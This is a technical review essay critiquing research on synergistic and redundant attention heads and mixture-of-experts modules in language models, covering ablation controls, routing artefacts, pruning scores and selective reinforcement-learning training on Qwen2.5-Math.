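Huang's five selected heads clearly matter for copying, but the evidence doesn't support calling them specifically copying heads. Ablating them hurt copying more than it hurt a simple addition task, by 0.139 nats. Random sets of heads showed a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. In a larger rerun, with 500 examples instead of 200, the gap shrank to 0.056 nats and random sets matched it 27% of the time. Ablating the selected heads still hurt copying more than ablating either kind of control.

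Quirke used this comparison to select heads. He tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times, with factual questions as a control. A set's *selectivity* is the damage that ablating it does to one kind of prompt minus the largest damage to any other kind. For sums with clock times in a Qwen model, ablating five heads did 1.875 nats of damage to the target and at most 0.486 nats to any other kind. Quirke found a cleanly selective set in 13 of 18 combinations of model and prompt type. Researchers who claim that synergistic heads serve integration could calculate selectivity with integration-heavy prompts as the target.

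Even a selective effect doesn't establish what a head does. In the clock example, restoring one head's normal activity on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage caused by removing it. Quirke then copied the head's activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt to test whether the model would add instead. The addition answer's score rose by 1.209 nats, but it rose by 1.338 nats in a control where both prompts used the same operation, so the head was carrying something broader than an instruction to add. Similarly, heavy damage after removing a synergistic head would show that the model needs the head, but not whether it needs it to combine information.

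The choice of measure can also decide the result. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four heads in GPT-2 small that usually attend from a verb to its subject. In a sentence beginning "The flower by the bed is", they forced these heads to attend only to "bed". On a scale from 0 (the model treats the bed as the subject) to 1 (it treats the flower as the subject), the average fell only from 0.94 to 0.72.

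They then made the same changes to random sets of four heads. The random heads had a larger effect than the syntax heads in 12.3% of simulations when the effect was measured on two chosen continuations (such as "blooming" and "made"), and in 3.5% when it was measured on the whole next-word distribution. At the usual 5% threshold, only the second result is significant. Correcting for the use of two measures would lower the threshold to 2.5%, and neither result would be significant. This test didn't match layers either, and it redirected attention instead of removing heads. Still, random heads came close to matching the effect of heads with a very visible specialisation.

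Removing some heads even improves accuracy. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, searched for sets of up to three such heads. They zeroed each head alone, kept the ten most promising, and tried every combination of up to three of them, then tested the best set on new questions. Accuracy rose for all 12 pairs of model and task. Most gains were between 1 and 3 percentage points, but SmolLM3 went from 70.4% to 83.5% on arithmetic. They compared these results only with the intact model, so we don't know how unusual such heads are.

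They also give a small theoretical example of how training can produce a harmful head. One task requires the model to ignore a feature, and another requires it to multiply the same feature by $a$. Training on both equally leads the model to multiply the feature by $a/2$, with a squared error of $a^2/4$ on each task. If a single head carries the feature, removing that head cuts the error to zero on the first task and raises it to $a^2$ on the second.

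Behaviour divergence doesn't distinguish between these two changes, and accuracy does so only for the task the experimenter chose. Heads of this kind could also distort the MATH comparison. If a few of them were in the redundant set, disturbing the whole set would do less harm than disturbing only its other heads.

### Rival ways to find important heads

A random order is easy to beat, since ranking heads by many other properties could also do it. A stricter test compares the synergy ranking with scores designed to find important heads. The most direct score is the damage from removing each head alone, as in Huang's study. Measuring it takes one extra run of the model per head, which is practical for a few hundred heads.

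Four of the five heads that Huang found most damaging to ablate are in GPT-2's first two layers, and the fifth is in the last layer. If GPT-2 small has the same profile as the models that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues mapped, these heads are in its redundant early and late layers. That would count against the idea that synergy identifies the heads that matter most. The heads' location is also a reason to worry about Zhang and colleagues' decision to exclude the first and last layers. But the result comes from one simple task in one small model, and zeroing may exaggerate the importance of early heads, because many later layers depend on the constant part of their output.

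Wang identified five induction heads in GPT-2 by their attention patterns, all in layers 5 to 7 (counting from 0). Removing them together destroyed 60.8% of the induction gain, so they matter for copying. None of them is among Huang's five. This is striking because both scores are reasonable measures of the same ability in the same model, although the two studies used different prompts and different kinds of ablation.

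The attention score is also unreliable across models. In GPT-2 medium, removing the five heads with the clearest induction pattern destroyed only 4.7%, while removing the rest of their community destroyed 75.4%. Other heads can presumably take over (the self-repair problem), so a score that picks heads one by one may miss most of what the model relies on.

A cheaper alternative is *logit contribution*, which measures how far a head's output directly favours the right token over a wrong one:

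$$c_h = a_h \cdot (u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}}).$$

Here $a_h$ is what the head adds to the stream, and each $u$ is the vector that the model uses to compute that token's logit. The formula leaves out the final rescaling. If $a_h$ is (2, 1) and the difference between the two token vectors is (1, −1), the head contributes 1 to the logit difference. This score uses the direction of a head's output, which the synergy score discards, and it needs only one run of the model. However, it counts only the head's direct effect on the output, so a head in an early layer that supplies later heads with essential information can have a contribution of zero.

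A score that measures the damage from ablating a head should identify the most damaging heads better than synergy does, so synergy could do worse on this test and still be informative. It would be more useful to compare heads that do equal damage when ablated alone. Synergy is a property of pairs, so if the theory is right, a pair's synergy should help predict the effect of ablating both heads, beyond what their separate effects predict. Ranking heads by average synergy does not test this.

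### Can the middle layers go?

Some studies pruned middle layers with little loss of performance. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the tasks in those studies needed little integration. They also cite contrary findings that intermediate layers had richer representations than outer ones and were responsible for generalising to unfamiliar kinds of data.

The reply's prediction involves differences between both layers and tasks, since the middle layers have to become more important relative to the others when a task needs more integration. If removing a middle layer lowers the score by 2 percentage points on a simple task and by 30 on a mathematical one, that fits the prediction. But if removing an outer layer also lowers the mathematical score by 30 points, then mathematics is just more fragile.

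There is little direct evidence for this. Zhang and colleagues claim that GSM8K and MATH are more sensitive to such interventions, but they cite only the two papers that introduced these benchmarks, and neither is a study of removing layers. Their own head ablations all use GSM8K, with no simpler task for comparison.

Better evidence comes from *Transformer Layers as Painters*, a 2025 paper by Qi Sun and colleagues, who skipped and reordered the middle layers of Llama 2 models. Scores fell more steeply on GSM8K and a set of science questions than on language tasks, which supports the first half of the reply. The researchers also found the middle layers much more interchangeable than the first and last ones, which fits less well with the idea that the core is vital and the periphery expendable. GSM8K also requires a long written solution, where small errors add up, so its steeper fall may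 be due as much to length as to integration.

The two sides may also be talking about different things. One of the pruning papers that Zhang and colleagues cite is called *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, and a model's deeper layers are not the same as its middle layers. Pruning a layer also removes its feed-forward network, which the synergy maps of heads leave out. In the pruning literature, "redundant" means that the model works without the layer, perhaps because the layer does very little. In information decomposition, it means that something else carries the same information, so a layer can easily be redundant in one sense and not the other.

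Matched pairs of short questions would give a cleaner test. Answering "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" takes one fact, while answering "In which town was the author of *Hamlet* born?" takes two, and both answers are brief. An experimenter could remove either the high-scoring or the low-scoring heads from the same layers and measure the log-probability of each correct answer. If synergy supports integration, removing the high-scoring heads should lower the log-probability more than removing the low-scoring ones, and the gap should be wider for the two-fact questions. Removing whole layers at different depths and asking the same questions would test the reply to the pruning studies.

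## Mixture-of-experts modules as units

The findings on experts come from one research group and one model, DeepSeek V2 Lite, whereas those on attention heads come from two groups and several models. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used that one model to test whether a synergistic core also appears when the units are feed-forward networks that a router switches on and off. This switching affects both what the score measures and what happens when a unit is removed.

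### Routing in DeepSeek V2 Lite

DeepSeek V2 Lite has 27 layers. According to *Rewiring Experts on the Fly* (2025), the first layer has an ordinary feed-forward network, and each of the other 26 has 64 *routed* experts and two *shared* experts. For each token, the model runs both shared experts and the six routed experts that the router picks, so it uses only 2.4 billion of its 15.7 billion parameters. *Beyond Routing* (2026) gives the same numbers of experts for the layer it examined.

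For a token with input $x$, the experts in a layer add

$$\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{shared}} f_k(x) \;+\; \sum_{k\,\in\,T(x)} g_k(x)\, f_k(x)$$

to the residual stream. Here $T(x)$ is the set of six routed experts that the router picks, $f_k(x)$ is the output of expert $k$, and $g_k(x)$ is its *gate weight*, which the router also sets. In total there are 1,664 routed and 52 shared experts, which form about 1.5 million pairs.

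### The expert results

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues defined an expert's activity as the L2 norm of its output vector and calculated the scores as they did for heads. The average synergy-redundancy rank was again highest in the middle layers. Removing experts in order of rank also changed the model's predictions more than removing them in random order, as measured by behaviour divergence.

For the test on MATH problems, the team added noise to all the parameters of the chosen experts. They report that disturbing synergistic components did disproportionate damage. This treatment was harsher than the one for heads, where they added noise only to the query and output projections. An expert in this kind of model multiplies the results of two matrices and passes the product through a third, so errors in the three compound. If each matrix made its result 10% too large, the output would be about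 33% too large (ignoring the activation function).

The team scored attention heads in the other models and experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite, so no model has scores for both. That model also has 16 attention heads per layer, 432 in all. Scoring them would show whether its head and expert scores peak at the same depth.

### Series that are mostly zeros

On average, a routed expert runs on 6/64 of the tokens, or about nine in a 100-token response. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues don't explain what they recorded for the other 91 tokens. The public ΦID code they cite doesn't show this either, because it takes finished time series as input.

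When an expert didn't run on a token, the team probably recorded a zero, which is the simplest option. Dropping those tokens would leave too little data, because the calculation requires both experts' values at two consecutive steps. If the router's choices were independent, all four values would exist in about one transition in 13,000, and the 60 responses contain only 5,940 transitions. Running every expert on every token just for the recording would fill the gaps with outputs that the model never uses.

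Zeros can make two experts look closely related when the only thing they share is the router's timing. In this invented series, the router picks experts A and B at the same four tokens:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

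At the four tokens where the experts run, the correlation between their norms is exactly zero. Over all twelve tokens it is 0.94, or about 1.6 bits of mutual information under a Gaussian estimator. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reports that real routers run some pairs of experts together far more often than chance would predict.

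Routing can also produce apparent synergy. Suppose that an expert runs on 10% of tokens, that the router keeps it for the next token half of the time, and that its norm is always the same when it runs. The correlation between its consecutive values is then 4/9. With a Gaussian estimator and MMI, two such experts would get these scores:

| | Persistent synergy (bits) | Persistent redundancy (bits) |
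|---|---|---|
| Router always picks both together | 0 | 0.16 |
| Router picks each independently | 0.32 | 0 |

The second row repeats the case of the independent pair in a new setting. If the routers in the middle layers tended to keep the same experts for longer runs of tokens, those experts could score highly even if no later component combined their outputs. This could easily be checked by replacing every nonzero norm with 1 and recomputing the map. If the middle-layer peak remained, the routing pattern alone would be enough to produce it.

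The score is also unreliable when an expert doesn't run during a response, because the expert's series is then constant and its correlation with anything else is undefined. An expert that runs on a random 1% of tokens is absent from 37% of 100-token responses. If the software counts an undefined correlation as zero information, rarely used experts get low synergy and low redundancy, which puts them near the middle of the list and leaves mostly regularly used experts at both ends.

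### What removing an expert does

An experimenter can remove a routed expert in two ways, by deleting its output whenever the router picks it, or by taking it off the router's list so that the next-best expert runs instead. The difference is easiest to see in a small layer that runs two experts per token and rescales their gate weights to sum to one. If the router gives experts A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the results are:

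| | What the layer adds |
|---|---|
| Intact | $0.625 f_A + 0.375 f_B$ |
| A's output deleted | $0.375 f_B$ |
| A off the router's list | $0.6 f_B + 0.4 f_C$ |

If C does nearly the same job as A, the second kind of removal should barely affect the model's performance, but the first may harm it. An experiment on redundancy should therefore specify which kind it used. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues' methods section describes only the removal of attention heads, so we don't know which kind they used for experts. A shared expert has no replacement on the router's list, so removing one always leaves a gap.

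Either kind of removal also changes the input to later routers, which may then pick different experts. When two experts have nearly equal router scores, a small change in the input can switch which one is picked, and the resulting change in the output may be much larger. Running the ablated model with the intact model's routing choices would separate this effect from the loss of the expert itself.

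### Matching for usage

Removing an expert has no direct effect at tokens where the router wouldn't have picked it. If experts are used at the average rate, removing a tenth of the routed experts (166) cancels about 16 of the model's 156 expert runs per token. If the 166 most synergistic experts each ran on 20% of tokens, removing them would cancel about 33. We would then expect more damage from removing this set even if synergy made no difference. Adding noise to experts instead of removing them has the same problem, because the noise affects the output only when the expert runs.

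If rarely used experts do sit in the middle of the ranking, and usage explains the damage from ablation, then removing experts from *either* end should do more damage than removing them at random, because a random set would include many that rarely run. A curve for redundant-first removal would test this.

A matched control would pair each high-scoring routed expert with a lower-scoring one from the same layer that runs about equally often. Shared experts need a separate analysis. They are only 3% of the experts but account for a quarter of all expert runs, so having a few more of them in one set than in the other could determine the result. They are also hard to match, because each layer has only two.

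### Scores from expert pruning

Engineers want to know which experts matter because all the experts must stay in memory even though few run at once. Deleting the least useful ones reduces the memory needed to run the model. To choose which to delete, pruning researchers record each expert's activity on sample text, score it, and remove the experts with the lowest scores. Tseng and colleagues compare four such scores. The last two columns below show these scores for two invented experts, a generalist that runs on 20 tokens with norm 2 and gate weight 0.1, and a specialist that runs on 2 tokens with norm 10 and gate weight 0.3.

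| Score | Definition | Generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Number of tokens on which the expert runs | 20 | 2 |
| EAN | Sum of its output norms | 40 | 20 |
| MAN | Average norm over the tokens on which it runs | 2 | 10 |
| REAP | Average of gate weight times norm over those tokens | 0.2 | 3 |

The generalist scores higher on frequency and EAN, and the specialist scores higher on MAN and REAP. REAP, introduced by Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) in *REAP the Experts*, averages only over tokens where the expert runs, so the score doesn't depend on how often that happens. Using REAP, they deleted half the experts in two very large models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2, and lost at most 2% accuracy on writing code. A randomly chosen expert may therefore be dispensable for a given task, which makes a random set a weak baseline for any sensible ranking.

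Tseng and colleagues tested these scores and a new one, HOPE, in 54 combinations of model, sample text, benchmark and pruning rate. Frequency came last of the five in 43 of them. Since the other four all take account of the size of an expert's output, this suggests that matching experts for usage alone isn't enough, and that a good control should also match their gate-weighted norms. Usage may still matter, because frequency was compared only with these methods and not with random selection.

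HOPE is the pruning score closest in spirit to the synergy work because it includes pairs. For experts $i$ and $j$ it uses

$$F_{ij} = \operatorname{mean}\; g_i(x)\,g_j(x)\,\lVert f_i(x)\rVert_2\,\lVert f_j(x)\rVert_2,$$

where the mean runs over the tokens on which both experts run. The method then looks for the set of experts to delete whose entries in $F$ have the smallest sum. With the terms for pairs set to zero, it deletes the same experts as REAP, so any advantage over REAP comes from the pairs. HOPE had the best average rank overall. Its lead was greatest when it deleted 40 to 50% of the experts, and it helped more with coding and multi-step reasoning than with simple recall.

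$F$ doesn't measure synergy, although Tseng and colleagues describe experts with high pair scores as cooperative. Two experts that write identical vectors would have a high $F$ even though they are completely redundant. The pair terms come from squaring the error. If two experts each add a vector of length 1 in the same direction, deleting one gives a squared error of 1 and deleting both gives 4, although neither expert affects the other. The formula also ignores direction, so it still gives 4 when the vectors are at right angles and the true squared error is 2.

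HOPE is still a useful example of how to test synergy. Tseng and colleagues started from a strong score for single experts, added a measure of pairs, and checked whether this improved the selection of experts to prune. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published such a test for persistent synergy, or even compared persistent synergy with frequency, REAP or any other pruning score.

### Two experts in layers 3 and 4

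The evidence that fits the expert results least well comes from DeepSeek V2 Lite itself. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for experts that produce extremely large outputs and found two in this model, expert 54 in layer 3 and expert 38 in layer 4. They removed both experts by skipping them whenever the router picked them, and compared the result with removing two random experts, either from anywhere in the model or from the same layers. They averaged the random results over five runs.

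| Removed from DeepSeek V2 Lite | GSM8K accuracy | Average over nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.83% | 60.27% |
| The two super experts | 9.78% | 43.90% |
| Two random experts | 37.38% | 60.30% |
| Two random experts, same layers | 37.22% | 60.18% |

Other models have similar experts. Removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B cut its GSM8K accuracy from 89.61% to 42.38%. Removing ten from DeepSeek-R1 cut its score on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, from 97.6% to 4%.

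Su and colleagues traced the damage to *attention sinks*. Many heads put most of their attention on one uninformative token, usually the first in the text, and models depend on this pattern. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router strongly favors the super experts for that token. Their huge outputs enter the residual stream and mark the token for later heads. Removing the super experts reduced attention to the sink by around 90% in most layers.

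The synergy score is poorly suited to detecting such experts. It uses activity recorded while the model generates its answer, so it misses their crucial effect on the first token, which is part of the prompt. A Gaussian estimator also ignores the absolute size of a series, and these experts differ from others in the size of their activity. They are in early layers, where the published map shows mostly redundant experts, but their own scores are unknown.

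These two experts could distort the ablation results in either direction. A random quarter of the routed experts contains at least one of them about 44% of the time, so the random set could look important by chance. If both rank near the top for synergy, they could account for much of the damage from removing synergistic experts. Su and colleagues found the same two in the base model and in the chat version that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used, so it would be easy to report where the two experts rank and to repeat the experiment with both left intact.

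### Beyond one model

Riedl and Rosas write that the synergistic core holds for "routed experts" as well as attention heads, and conclude that it is a general property of trained transformers. They add no new data on experts. Zhang and colleagues studied only models without experts, so their partial replication doesn't cover this result.

Mixture-of-experts models also differ too much for one to represent the rest. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral have no shared experts. GLM-4.5-Air has one per layer, and its router picks 8 of 128 routed experts. Qwen3.5-122B, one of the models that Tseng and colleagues pruned, has 256 experts per layer and runs eight of them per token, so an average expert would run on about three tokens of a 100-token response. Repeating the analysis on this model would require much longer recordings and an explicit rule for the missing values when an expert does not run.

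## Training only the synergistic or the redundant heads

Ablation can show that a model gets worse without certain heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also tried to improve a model by training only selected heads. They reasoned that if synergistic heads matter most for complex tasks, training only those should help more than training others.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. They updated only the half of its heads with the highest synergy-redundancy ranks, the half with the lowest, or a random half, and ran each version five times with reinforcement learning and five times with supervised fine-tuning. Updating the synergistic half gave the best results with reinforcement learning, but the choice of heads made no significant difference with supervised fine-tuning.

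### Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO

In supervised fine-tuning, the model reads a problem with a written solution, and training raises the probability of each token in that solution. For a problem $q$ and a solution $y$, it minimises

$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid q, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token. The solutions came from OpenMathInstruct-2, a large public collection of worked maths problems.

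In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and learns from a score. The team used GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, which samples several responses to the same question and compares them with each other. A response usually earns a reward $R_i$ of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if not. Its *advantage* is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{sd}(R)}.$$

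If two of eight responses are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right responses more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model. For each token it maximises

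$$\min\big(rA,\ \operatorname{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $r$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token in a good response gains nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | OpenMathInstruct-2 | MATH training set |
| Source of solutions | The dataset | The model itself |
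| Amount of training | Not stated | 5,000 steps, 8 responses per step, up to 1,024 tokens each |
| Test | MATH | MATH |
| Synergistic half against random half | Not significant | Synergistic ahead, Hedges' g about 1.4 |
| Synergistic half against redundant half | Not significant | Synergistic ahead, Hedges' g about 5.0 |
| Random half against redundant half | Not significant | Not significant |

The synergistic and redundant halves together contain every head, and a random half takes about equally from each, so we would expect its result to fall between theirs. The team didn't compare these results with the untrained model or with a model whose heads were all trained, so we can't tell how much of the benefit of ordinary training comes from training only the synergistic half. This matters because the preprint suggests that targeted updates could make training more efficient.

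### What a Hedges' g of 5 means

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples:

$$g = \left(1-\frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2)-9}\right)\frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2}{s},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of runs and $s$ is their pooled standard deviation. With five runs in each group, the correction factor is 0.90.

Suppose five runs with one set of heads score 60.0, 60.1, 60.2, 60.3 and 60.4%, and five runs with another set each score 0.9 points less. The standard deviation within each group is 0.16 points, so g is 5.1. If the runs in each group were 1 point apart instead of 0.1, the same 0.9-point gap would give a g of 0.5. A large g means that the groups barely overlap, but not that the gain is large enough to matter. The preprint's text gives no accuracies or standard deviations, so we can't convert its effect sizes into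 percentage points.

The advantage over redundant heads is very unlikely to be due to chance, since a g of 5.0 with five runs per group corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00002 in an ordinary t-test. The advantage over random heads is much weaker. Its g of 1.4 gives a p-value of about 0.04, which would not be significant after a standard correction for the three comparisons made under reinforcement learning. The 95% interval for that g is roughly 0 to 2.8.

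The three reinforcement learning results are also consistent with each other only if the random runs varied more than the others. The gap between synergistic and random heads is 1.4, and the gap between synergistic and redundant heads is 5.0, so random and redundant heads differ by 3.6. That difference would be highly significant if all groups had equal spread, but the preprint marks it as not significant. If the synergistic and redundant runs had the same spread, the standard deviation of the random runs must have been at least 2.4 times as large. A t-test that allows for such unequal spreads gives a p-value slightly above 0.05 for synergistic against random heads.

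The extra spread may have arisen because each random run used a different set of heads, with some sets much better than others. The preprint doesn't specify whether the team drew a new set for each run. If the team did, the individual results could show whether some random halves did as well as the synergistic half.

### Picking the best checkpoint

For each reinforcement-learning run, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reported the best MATH score among the late checkpoints. (According to the caption, these are the last five evaluations, but it lists six, from step 2,500 to step 5,000.) Because they used the same benchmark to choose the checkpoint, the reported scores overestimate performance on new problems. If checkpoints differ only by independent, normally distributed noise, the best of six is on average 1.27 standard deviations above their mean.

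This applies to all three groups, so it would favour the synergistic heads only if their scores were the most erratic. It can also inflate g, because the maximum of six noisy scores varies less from run to run than a single score does. In the extreme case where checkpoint noise is the only source of variation, taking the maximum shrinks the standard deviation to about 0.64 of its original size, so a true g of 3.2 would appear as 5.0. Using the scores at step 5,000 or choosing checkpoints on a separate set of problems would avoid this. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, because its final checkpoint was also the best.

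### Random rewards in Qwen2.5-Math

The choice of model is a more serious problem. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards often failed to help Llama 3 or OLMo 2.

They attribute this to the clipping limit. Random advantages average to zero, so the upward and downward pushes on a token cancel as long as its probability stays near the old value. Above the upper limit only downward pushes remain, and below the lower limit only upward ones. But a token with a probability of 0.85 can't reach its upper limit, which is 1.02. Clipping can therefore only push it up on balance, so training strengthens what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason by writing code that it doesn't run, and random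 and other uninformative rewards increased the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is recalling the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, both rates were zero. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems. Its performance improved steadily with correct rewards, did not reliably improve with random rewards, and collapsed when wrong answers were rewarded.

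Wu and colleagues also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the chat template, the fixed text placed around each question. The untrained model did far better without the template than with it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a related objection, that the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, didn't match official or standardised evaluations of the same models.

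Contamination is unlikely to be the only reason that random rewards raise accuracy. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), they raised the accuracy of a version of OLMo 2 from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, even though the prompts had random tokens in place of a question after the instruction to solve the maths problem. The paper reports the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and attributes it to useful behaviour that the starting model can already produce. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped Llama on two kinds of task but not on others. A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), lists clipping, contamination and the strength of the starting model as competing explanations and describes the question as open.

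All three groups trained on the same rewards, so this doesn't explain why one half of the heads did better than the other, but it makes the gain much harder to interpret. The synergistic half may contain the heads best able to learn new reasoning, or those best able to adjust to a template, switch to code or retrieve a remembered answer. The published tests of random rewards described here used 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, so the effect may differ in size in the 1.5B model.

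Rerunning the training with random rewards would help separate these possibilities. If the synergistic half still performed better, its advantage wouldn't depend on learning which answers are right. Testing the trained models on newly generated problems would show whether the advantage extends beyond material the model may have memorised.

### Generalisation and memorisation

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues explain the difference between the two kinds of training by saying that supervised fine-tuning encourages memorisation and reinforcement learning encourages generalisation. On this view, a model can store memorised facts anywhere, so it doesn't matter which heads supervised fine-tuning trains, but generalisation depends on the synergistic core.

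They cite *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), which compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on a card game and a visual navigation task, then changed the rules or the images. Models trained by reinforcement learning performed better after the changes. This is evidence about behaviour, and the paper's definition of memorisation excludes literal copies of training data inside the model, so it doesn't support a claim about where memorised facts are stored. The paper also found that reinforcement learning worked only after supervised training had stabilised the format of the model's answers.

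The MATH experiment has no such change of rules. Its models were trained with reinforcement learning on MATH problems and tested on problems of the same kind. Possible contamination makes that test an even poorer measure of generalisation. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), the Qwen team acknowledges in its technical report that MATH's training and test problems are very similar.

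Newer studies also weaken the contrast between reinforcement learning and supervised training. Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, trained one model on the same maths problems with both methods. Reinforcement learning produced small gains in maths and a slight loss on tests of general knowledge, while supervised training produced larger gains and larger losses. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, attributes the gap in generalization largely to training data and tries to close it by filtering the data for supervised training. In the selective-training experiment, the two methods used different data, among other differences, so the method itself may not explain the results.

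The amount of feedback may be another reason. A written solution of 300 tokens gives the model 300 training targets, which may be enough to train any half of the heads. GRPO gives one score per response, so its results may depend more on which heads are already close to useful behaviour.

The supervised result also doesn't establish that there was no effect. With five runs per group, a true g of 1.4 would reach significance only about half the time, so supervised training could easily have had the same advantage over random heads without a significant result. An effect of 5.0 would almost certainly have been significant, so the two methods probably do differ in the gap between synergistic and redundant heads, at least relative to the spread between runs. Testing the difference between the methods directly, in percentage points, would be better than comparing which results were significant.

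In their discussion, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues write that reinforcement learning of the core improved performance "where supervised fine-tuning failed". But they report only that the three groups didn't differ significantly under supervised fine-tuning, which could happen if all three improved. Riedl and Rosas repeat the finding without new experiments and suggest that synergistic representations "require reinforcement-driven optimization to unlock". The evidence comes from one small model and one benchmark, which isn't enough to show that reinforcement learning is required.

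### Useful heads and trainable heads

Even a flawless version of this experiment would measure something different from ablation. Suppose the right output is $3x_A + x_B$, where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. The model has two units and outputs $ax_A + bx_B$, with $a = 3$ and $b = 0$. Its average squared error is 1.

| | Error after removing the unit | Error after training only that unit |
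|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 10 | 1 |
| Unit B | 1 | 0 |

Unit A is essential, but training it further cannot reduce the error. Training unit B can remove the whole error, even though B does nothing yet. Removing a unit shows how much the present model relies on it, whereas training only that unit shows whether changing it can improve the result.

High-scoring heads did well on both measures, which this example shows is not guaranteed. But the synergistic half probably also has more heads from the middle layers, and those could be both important and easy to improve for reasons unrelated to synergy. Heads can also change roles during training. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) tracked attention heads in the same 1.5B model during GRPO and found some that became active only as training progressed. Training a head could therefore help because of the role it takes on, and its synergy score from before training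 might no longer apply. Recomputing the scores after training would show whether the heads that improved the model had stayed synergistic.
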